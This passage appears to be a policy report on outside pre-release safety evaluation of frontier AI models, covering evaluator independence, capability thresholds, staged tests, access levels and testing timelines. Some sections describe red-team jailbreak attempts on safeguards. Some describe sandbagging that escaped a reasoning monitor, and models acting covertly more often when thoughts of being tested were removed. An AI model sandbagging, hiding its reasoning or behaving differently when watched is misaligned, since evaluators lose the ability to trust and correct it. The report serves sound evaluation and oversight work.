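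Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Such a term would be a serious problem in a pre-release test, because if an evaluator found a model so dangerous that the developer never released it, the public would not learn of the finding.

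Developers also want time to fix problems before a report comes out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this. This delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit, as long as the contract sets a deadline.

**Disagreements.** Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or directly to the committee. Readers also need to know what the two sides disagreed about. OpenAI set a useful precedent for this with gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download. It asked outside experts to review its method of training the model to be as dangerous as possible, since few organisations could have repeated the work. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

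**Payment and staff.** OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and promises that no payment depends on the result. Some decline, including Transluce, which is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who will work on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The contract should limit this kind of veto to those grounds, or the developer could use it to keep out a critic.

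### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and AEF-1

Evaluators have begun to set terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
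2. Developers use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit.
4. Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding they can count on even when they report bad news.
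5. Evaluators have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The first four conditions would also suit an ordinary pre-release test. Transluce's pilot meets the condition on payment but not all the others. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can also ask it to redact any non-public information. That covers far more than the letter's list, because most of what an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

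The letter points to AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard for outside evaluations. AEF-1 is voluntary and about 19 pages long, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its early adopters include METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of its provisions. The developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation is concurrently employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

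Bak-Coleman objects that this question does not cover people who have just left the developer or are about to join it. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the talks, but the question did not require it to. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

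A second gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator, though it requires disclosure if a competitor owns a stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman claims that the clause on control would not rule out Anthropic controlling Goodfire, but does not say that Anthropic controls it.

Rules to close both gaps would be easy to write, but many people who can run these tests learned how at a developer, so a long ban would exclude some of the best of them. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction. American heart specialists use a milder rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant industry tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Similarly, an evaluator who had recently left a developer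 could help build the tests but leave the conclusions to others.

### Accreditation, neutral assignment and levels of assurance

Even with better contracts and disclosure, the developer still chooses who tests its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help fund them through a fee paid by developers that opt in, and assign them to audits. Because the developer would no longer choose its auditor, an auditor could displease a developer without losing its next job.

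The opt-in fee is a weak point because a developer that expects an unwelcome result can stay out. The clearinghouse might also be less neutral than its designers hope. The Federation wants private auditors to do the testing partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions and growing partisan influence have weakened federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same partisan influence when it decides whom to accredit. Auditors would also have to be assigned by skill, because a team that is good at testing for biological weapons risks may be poor at testing for cyberattack risks.

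Brundage and colleagues would deal with the skill problem by accrediting auditors in particular specialties. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. It could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead takes as its model Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, whose history goes back to the dangers of steam boilers, and urges governments to set up something similar before an AI disaster.

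All of these are proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than people. Accreditation could fail in this way if it let a developer point to a certificate after a narrow test. It also needs agreed standards, which are only starting to appear. The AI Security Institute reports that an international network of government institutes has completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators.

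Even a well-accredited auditor may have seen very little, so Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

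A high level would not mean that a model was safe, since an auditor could establish with great confidence that it was dangerous. A developer might still advertise the level as a safety rating, so any published level should appear next to the audit's conclusion. The proposal also comes partly from people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have an interest in the outcome because their organisations could expect more work if developers took it up.

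## Setting thresholds and dividing the tests into stages

After signing a contract, the evaluator and the developer still have to agree on what to test for. They can start from the decision that the results will inform. If no possible result would change the safeguards, the launch date or the list of customers, there is little reason to run the test before release. Both sides should write down before testing who might do what harm with the model, how capable it would have to be to make a difference, and what the developer will do if it is that capable.

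### From a threat model to a threshold

A threat model is a plausible route by which an AI model could lead to severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. The most common threat models in these policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

A threat model has to be more specific than that to be useful in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophic scenarios for cyber misuse: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each one, OpenAI considers whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that attackers need, including both small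 groups and well-resourced ones. OpenAI also has a threat model in which the AI breaks into something on its own initiative, without a human attacker.

OpenAI turns its threat models into two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help "novices" (people with a basic relevant background) make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process itself through connected laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for models at either threshold, and also during development for those at Critical.

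OpenAI applied the stricter rule for the first time in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after early tests of Astra, a model still in development, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold, and OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards. OpenAI first responded more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. It was right to act first, because a developer that waits for proof has no extra protection while gathering it.

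Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Both let developers choose their own thresholds.

### From words to a test score

OpenAI's biology tests for Astra show how a threshold described in words can be turned into a number. OpenAI's hypothesis is that novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, including techniques that nobody writes down. It gives the model four sets of questions about laboratory work and compares its scores with those of human experts. For three of the sets, the threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile expert score. For the set on unwritten knowledge, it is the score obtained by answering each question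 with the experts' most common answer.

| Question set | Bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

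With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed three of the four bars, and OpenAI treated it as High. Astra refused about 16 of the 60 questions about unwritten knowledge, and it would have missed the bar on that test if those refusals had counted as wrong. OpenAI counted them as correct to avoid understating the model's knowledge. SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Astra would score about 86% by that method, still above the bar. Testing a helpful-only model, which lacks the training to refuse, would largely remove the problem of how to score refusals.

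The translation is weakest at its first step, which uses a model's answers to questions about laboratory work to judge whether it could help a novice make a weapon. A novice may be unable to use good advice, as the low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggest. The bars may also be too high for a threshold about novices, who could learn a lot from an average expert. In virology the average expert scored 22.1%, so a model that scored 25% would beat the average expert and still fall short of the bar. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

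The thresholds for Critical have even less support. In one test, a model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function, which is a harmless stand-in for designing something dangerous. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing a number was difficult. Astra scored 0.40, and a helpful-only version, which had no refusal training, scored 0.35. A model without refusal training therefore does not always do better. OpenAI reported the higher score.

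A model can reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which has no numerical cutoff, by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. OpenAI judged Astra partly on long tests in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to successfully attack a version of a web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

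Irregular, the security firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The two sets of results may not conflict, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But someone has to decide what counts as hardened and how many systems are "many", and in this case OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation. Another developer could reach the opposite conclusion from the same wording and results.

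Vague thresholds are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. In its policy, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. This argument is reasonable for the final judgment, which has to combine several kinds of evidence, but not for the early tests, where a number fixed in advance is easy to apply and hard to dismiss afterwards.

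METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, uses two scores. The first is an early warning threshold, low enough that any model scoring below it almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability. The second is a best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. An evaluator who screens with the second score will miss any dangerous model that does slightly worse than expected.

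### Five stages

The following order is a proposal, put together from steps that developers and evaluators already use separately.

| Stage | Question | Main cost | Enter if | Leave when | Used now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Could the model be anywhere near the threshold? | Computing; little staff time | The model is new | All scores are below a low bar (stop), or one is above it (continue) | Yes, widely |
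| In-depth elicitation | Can a serious effort get the model to do the key tasks? | Specialists' time | Screening cannot rule the capability out | The model fails tasks the capability would require (stop), or does not (continue) | Yes, with varying effort |
| Realistic end-to-end tests | Can the model do the whole job? | Experts, long runs, realistic environments | Elicitation cannot rule the capability out | The evidence puts the model above or below the threshold, or the developer treats it as above | Yes for cyberattacks; less for biology |
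| Safeguard tests | Can an attacker get at the capability anyway? | Skilled attackers, a great deal of computing | The model is at the threshold or treated as if it were | An agreed effort finds no serious way around the safeguards | Yes |
| Limited release | What goes wrong with real, vetted users? | Delay, vetting and monitoring | The remaining risk is acceptable for a few users but not yet for everyone | The developer has evidence to widen access or withdraw it | Sometimes |

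METR's template has the developer screen models with cheap public benchmarks, using thresholds well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024. A model that stays under all of these thresholds needs no intensive testing. For the most capable models, though, screening for cyber risk is now barely informative. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach the High risk level, and has since retired the test because newer models do too well on it. Astra got full marks on one of the replacements, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. When a model's predecessor has already crossed a threshold, the evaluator can skip screening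 for that danger and spend the time on harder tests.

**In-depth elicitation.** The evaluator looks for tasks that a model with the dangerous capability could almost certainly do, and tries hard to get the model being tested to do them. METR requires as much effort as a malicious actor who had stolen the model might make, including further training, better tools and several copies of the model working together. If the model still fails, the evaluator can reasonably rule out the capability. Microsoft's policy has a comparable step, a "deeper capability assessment" that places a model at low, medium, high or critical risk.

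**Realistic end-to-end tests.** A model may be able to do every step of an attack separately and still fail to combine them. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra had to find the flaws, write the attack and make it work, using up to 64 subordinate agents. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks also test whether a model can combine the steps. The closest equivalent in biology is a laboratory uplift study, which is too slow for most pre-release schedules.

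Four private companies tried to get past Astra's safeguards before release. OpenAI gave them grey-box access, which here meant they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. The tests ran in stages. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) produced help that its policies forbid. It then checked how much of the model's ability survived, since some jailbreaks also make a model less competent. For this second check, it used a small part of a cyber benchmark first and the whole benchmark only if necessary. None of the four companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with writing attacks, and OpenAI put countermeasures in place. One measured part of those searches took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip.

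It is less clear how well safeguards must do before a model passes, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's 2025 policy for this. The choice of questions also affects the result. In OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests. SecureBio used different questions and found that the protected version refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. If an evaluator and a developer have not agreed on the questions and the pass mark, they could disagree about whether a model passed and both claim to be right.

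In developers' own policies, these stages fall into the two steps that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The capability step covers everything up to the end-to-end tests, and the safeguards step follows only if the model crosses a threshold. Outside evaluators can contribute to both steps. The Forum suggests that they review the design of the tests while the developer can still change it, and rerun tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold.

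### Testing with and without safeguards

The two-step approach has a gap, because a developer that finds no dangerous capability may never test its safeguards properly. Bowen and colleagues, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that every leading model needs both kinds of test. Tests without safeguards estimate the harm that could follow if someone stole the model or got round its protections. Tests with safeguards estimate what an attacker could do with the released version. There are four possible combinations of results:

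| | Safeguards reliably refuse | Safeguards often give way |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Release is probably safe, even if anyone can download the model | Release may be safe, but the developer must improve the safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Release may be safe if the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer guards it against theft | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

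Either test alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks safe, but one new jailbreak could expose any dangerous capability it has. A model that readily answers dangerous requests looks alarming, even if its answers are useless.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with a demonstration on four models from 2024, using a set of chemistry questions. They estimated ability with multiple-choice versions, which the models rarely refused, and used 39 open-ended versions to measure how often the models complied with dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. If the developer set the threshold at 60%, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, while o1 might be acceptable on OpenAI's servers. If the threshold were 80%,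 both could be released.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer should test safeguards even on a model that cannot do the dangerous thing, because the developer will need working safeguards for later models and should find out early whether it has them. Some would say that one convincing argument for safety is enough, so it does not matter whether such a model would refuse. The need for later safeguards is a good reason to check refusals quickly on every model, but hardly a reason to spend weeks having experts attack a harmless one. A more practical worry is that a helpful-only model is itself dangerous if it leaks, so the developer has to restrict and secure access to it.

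Outside evaluators used to get mainly models with safeguards in place. For Astra, SecureBio received a helpful-only version, another pre-release version and two set-ups with safeguards. METR and the AI Security Institute have also tested recent models with safeguards removed.

### Limited release and Project Glasswing

A developer can also release a model to a few chosen users first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic considered the model so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

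Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, organisations responsible for important software could use the model to find and fix flaws in that software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the project began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. Anthropic also limited the model's successors, Mythos 5 and 5.1, to vetted organisations.

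*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* is sceptical of the announcement. It draws a comparison with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when the company publicised the model's dangers while withholding it, and the world later adjusted to far more capable models. The article still allows that Anthropic's caution may have been justified. Competition was a bigger problem for the strategy. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later in April, and the AI Security Institute found that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on its cyber tests, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so the public did not receive an unrestricted equivalent. But the defenders' head start lasted only weeks, and no single developer could have made it much longer.

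Anthropic presented Glasswing as help for defenders rather than as a test. To also serve as a test stage, a limited release would need partners who report what goes wrong, a plan for monitoring their use, and a written statement of what would justify wider access. The results would also depend on which version partners use. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and then more widely through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Trusted partners with that level of access therefore provide little evidence of how well the standard safeguards will hold up against the public.

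### How misses compound

In a staged design, a dangerous model goes undetected if any one stage misses it. If screening catches 90% of dangerous models and in-depth testing catches 90% of those that reach it, together they catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. A third stage with the same rate would lower the total to 73%.

If the evaluator instead ran both tests on every model and acted on either warning, it would miss a dangerous model only if the model passed both. With independent errors, that would happen 1% of the time, so the pair would catch 99% of dangerous models. Staging the tests lowers this to 81% because the evaluator runs the expensive test only on models that the cheap one flags.

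Errors may not be independent, because a single cause, such as broken software or sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance), can defeat both tests. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected this on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows that a later stage might not expose a sandbagging model, though it does not show that Astra underperforms of its own accord, since it was following instructions.

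A later stage cannot catch a dangerous model that screening has already cleared, so the threshold for flagging a model at screening has to be low. If the second stage catches 90% of the dangerous models it receives, raising screening's catch rate from 90% to 99% raises the combined rate from 81% to 89%. If screening catches only 70%, the combined rate cannot exceed 70%, even with a perfect second stage.

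A low screening threshold also produces more false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that in-depth testing detects 90% of the dangerous models that reach it. With a high threshold, screening might flag 9 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones. Evaluators would then test 18 models in depth and catch 8.1 dangerous ones on average. With a low threshold, screening might flag nearly all 10 dangerous models and half of the harmless ones. Evaluators would then test about 55 models in depth but catch only 8.9 dangerous ones on average. Because of this trade-off, a low threshold makes most sense for the gravest harms. Evaluators could also randomly pick a few models that passed screening and test them in depth, which would give some idea of how many dangerous ones the screening misses.

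### One model in 20 business days

Suppose an evaluator has 20 business days, a period the EU Code of Practice gives as a guide, to test a model for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. The developer supplies the protected version and a helpful-only version. Both sides have agreed that if the model can break into a poorly defended company network without expert help, the developer will release it only with cyber safeguards and reserve the less restricted version for vetted users.

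On days 1 to 3, the evaluator checks the equipment on an older model and then screens the new one. The new model scores below the low bars for biology and AI research. It scores 35% on short cyber tasks, above the low bar of 10%, so only the cyberattack tests go on to the next stage.

On days 4 to 9, specialists give the helpful-only version of the model 20 tasks that any competent attacker could do. They have agreed to rule the capability out if it solves no more than two. At first it solves one. Then an engineer notices that a tool has been cutting off long results. With the tool repaired and a larger computing budget, the model solves nine, so the evaluator can no longer rule the capability out.

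The evaluators run the end-to-end tests on days 8 to 14. They start before elicitation has finished because the model has already solved too many tasks for them to rule out dangerous capabilities. The model breaks into a poorly defended simulated network on four of ten runs, which crosses the agreed threshold. It fails all ten runs against a well-defended network. The evaluators will have to mention in their report that ten failures are too few to show that it could never succeed there.

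From day 10 to day 17, a second team attacks the protected version. On day 13 it finds a jailbreak that works for many different requests. The developer has a fix ready on day 15, and the team spends two days trying variations on the jailbreak without success.

On days 18 to 20, the evaluator analyses the results and writes the report, and the developer checks it for factual errors. The vetted users receive the model after that, because limited release does not fit into the 20 days.

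The schedule works only because a single danger needed testing beyond screening and two teams could work at once. If biology had also needed further testing, the evaluator would have needed more people or more time. Alternatively, the developer could have treated the model as over the biology threshold and gone straight to testing the safeguards.

### Starting before the model is finished

Many evaluators do not have even 20 days, and each stage adds preparation, waiting and a decision. The AI Security Institute, for example, had limited time to examine whether Astra could evade monitoring and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent. An evaluator short of time might reasonably skip the stages and run only the most realistic test available.

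Evaluators can gain time by starting on earlier versions of the model. METR's template calls for full capability tests at least every six months, and whenever a developer trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. An outside auditor would receive scores and forecasts every three to six months. OpenAI's August warning about Astra came from tests of a model still in development, which left time to strengthen the safeguards before the September release.

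Testing early versions of a model also helps find faults in the tests. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, but was not told how many there were. Some early versions inferred that there was only one from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

An early version of a model can be less capable than the finished one, so a finding that it is not dangerous needs checking again on the final version. This means repeating the screening and any later test in which the model came close to the threshold. The evaluator can reasonably reuse the working equipment, the best prompts and any finding that the model is dangerous.

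## How much access the evaluator needs

How far an outside evaluator gets through these stages depends on what the developer lets it see and do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time. It aims to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary, because the EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

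### Access to the model

An evaluator with black-box access sends the model text and reads its replies. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internals or have some control over them. White-box access lets the evaluator use the internals fully, though the model can stay on the developer's servers.

Black-box access can include a helpful-only model and the ability to turn input and output filters on or off. Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 hacking tasks, tries and fails 15, and refuses the other 25. Its real success rate could be from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the 25 it could have done. A helpful-only version would attempt nearly all of them, which would remove most of that uncertainty. The evaluator should test both versions if it can, since removing refusals may change a model in other ways.

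Seeing the model's reasoning helps to explain failures. Leading models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can show an outside evaluator the raw text, a summary or nothing. From the raw text, an evaluator can often tell whether the model misread the task, ran into a broken tool or decided to refuse. METR (2026) had the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model reasoned a good deal about the test environment. But the text is not a complete record. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned the possibility of being in a test 0.8% of the time, while measurements of its internal states suggested unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time.

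Grey-box access can include the probabilities behind the model's output. A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has just computed, and a black-box evaluator sees only the token picked. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and the evaluator asks each question once, chance alone gives the score a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. An evaluator who can read the probability of each right answer avoids that error and is left only with the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The gain is larger for rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, but the evaluator can read its probability directly.

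This works best for short answers. A cyberattack with thousands of steps can succeed in too many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities, so the evaluator still has to do the runs. The benefit is also smaller for a model that reasons at length, because its answer depends on reasoning that the evaluator has to sample.

Evaluators can use further training (fine-tuning) to test for latent abilities, which a model has but does not show in response to ordinary prompts. They train the model on worked examples of similar tasks and check whether its score rises sharply. A large rise after a little training suggests that most of the ability was already there. A thief could fine-tune a stolen model in the same way, and so could any customer if the developer publishes the model's files or sells fine-tuning as a service.

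White-box access lets the evaluator read and change activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. It also lets the evaluator choose what the training rewards, whereas grey-box access lets them choose only the training data. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to activations because models increasingly recognise tests. In its joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to see whether this recognition affected its behaviour. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would therefore have found just over half of the covert behaviour that appeared when thoughts about testing were removed. The experiment measured the model's tendency to act covertly rather than its capabilities,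 but a model that behaves better when it suspects a test might also deliberately underperform on capability tests.

### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information a developer can share: what went into the training data, how it will deploy the model, what its own tests found, and how its safeguards work. Each can come in a minimal, substantial or comprehensive form.

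Minimal access to the developer's own tests is only a statement about the results, which the evaluator has to take on trust. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Substantial access adds the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Comprehensive access includes the full internal reports and transcripts, from which an evaluator could tell whether a low score came from the model's limits or from a badly run test.

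Other information helps the evaluator decide what to investigate. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, a low score in virology is less surprising, and the evaluator could check whether the model does better when given the papers. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, may include a rule that explains a failure.

Testing a model cannot answer some questions, so evaluators also need information about the company. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible bad behaviour somewhat reassured METR because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would not know whether the model had improved or had learned to evade monitoring, and it did not think a conventional pre-release test could settle this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access than usual for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March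 2026)* (2026), including their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and a good deal of information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

### Access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3

Charnock and colleagues propose three bundles of access and match each to one of the standards that the Code uses to explain "appropriate":

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Black-box: several versions, including helpful-only ones; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Grey-box: AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over sampling, and the filters' responses | White-box: AL2, plus full use of activations and filters, and training towards any goal |
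| **Information** | System prompt and tools; sensitive topics in the training data; statements about internal tests; how the filters work and how well | AL1, plus tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | AL2, plus full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
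| **Suits** | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A significant jump where release depends on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools can protect the model |
| **Code's wording** | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" processes |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, which the European Commission has not adopted. They had to infer a lot, as in their case for including helpful-only models in AL1. The Code expressly gives evaluators who monitor a model after release access to its least protected versions and its reasoning. They argue that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the cost and security risk to the developer are about the same. The argument is reasonable, but a developer could reply that the Code's drafters would have written this in if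 they had intended it. Charnock and colleagues also warn that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" may not be enough to comply.

On this scale, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol is AL1. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading developers, noting that developers have at various times given outsiders fine-tuning, output probabilities and control over sampling. These were separate cases, though, and it would be new for one evaluator to get all three for an unreleased model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. By November, Goodfire had agreed to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

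A weakness of the scheme is that the access level depends on the size of the jump in capability, which nobody knows until the model is tested. A developer could avoid this problem by starting every new model at AL1 and agreeing in advance to move to AL2 if screening cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

### Twenty business days and actual practice

The Code treats at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", which leaves room for exceptions. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, has the same figure for substantially new systems.

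Developers have usually given less. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published access periods with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The table below lists some of these periods, along with METR's more recent test of Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
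| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | 10 business days |

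METR came closest to the Code's figure with GPT-5. It received the first version exactly 20 business days before the launch, but its work took three weeks, and it is unclear whether access lasted until release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, one developer reported that its longest continuous period of access was between two and three weeks. Longer periods are possible, since individual experts who probed GPT-4o in 2024 seem to have had about two and a half months before launch. Many developers publish no figures, and their evaluators may have had more or less time.

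Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems using existing tests, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt their tools or repeat a failed test. Apollo Research had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version 12 days before launch and a second two days later, and decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Declining was more honest than publishing a clean result from a test that could not have found much, but it meant that Anthropic released the model without Apollo's opinion.

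More time has a drawback even for the evaluator, because a developer that is still training the model may change it a lot over 20 business days.

### Why one kind of access rarely replaces another

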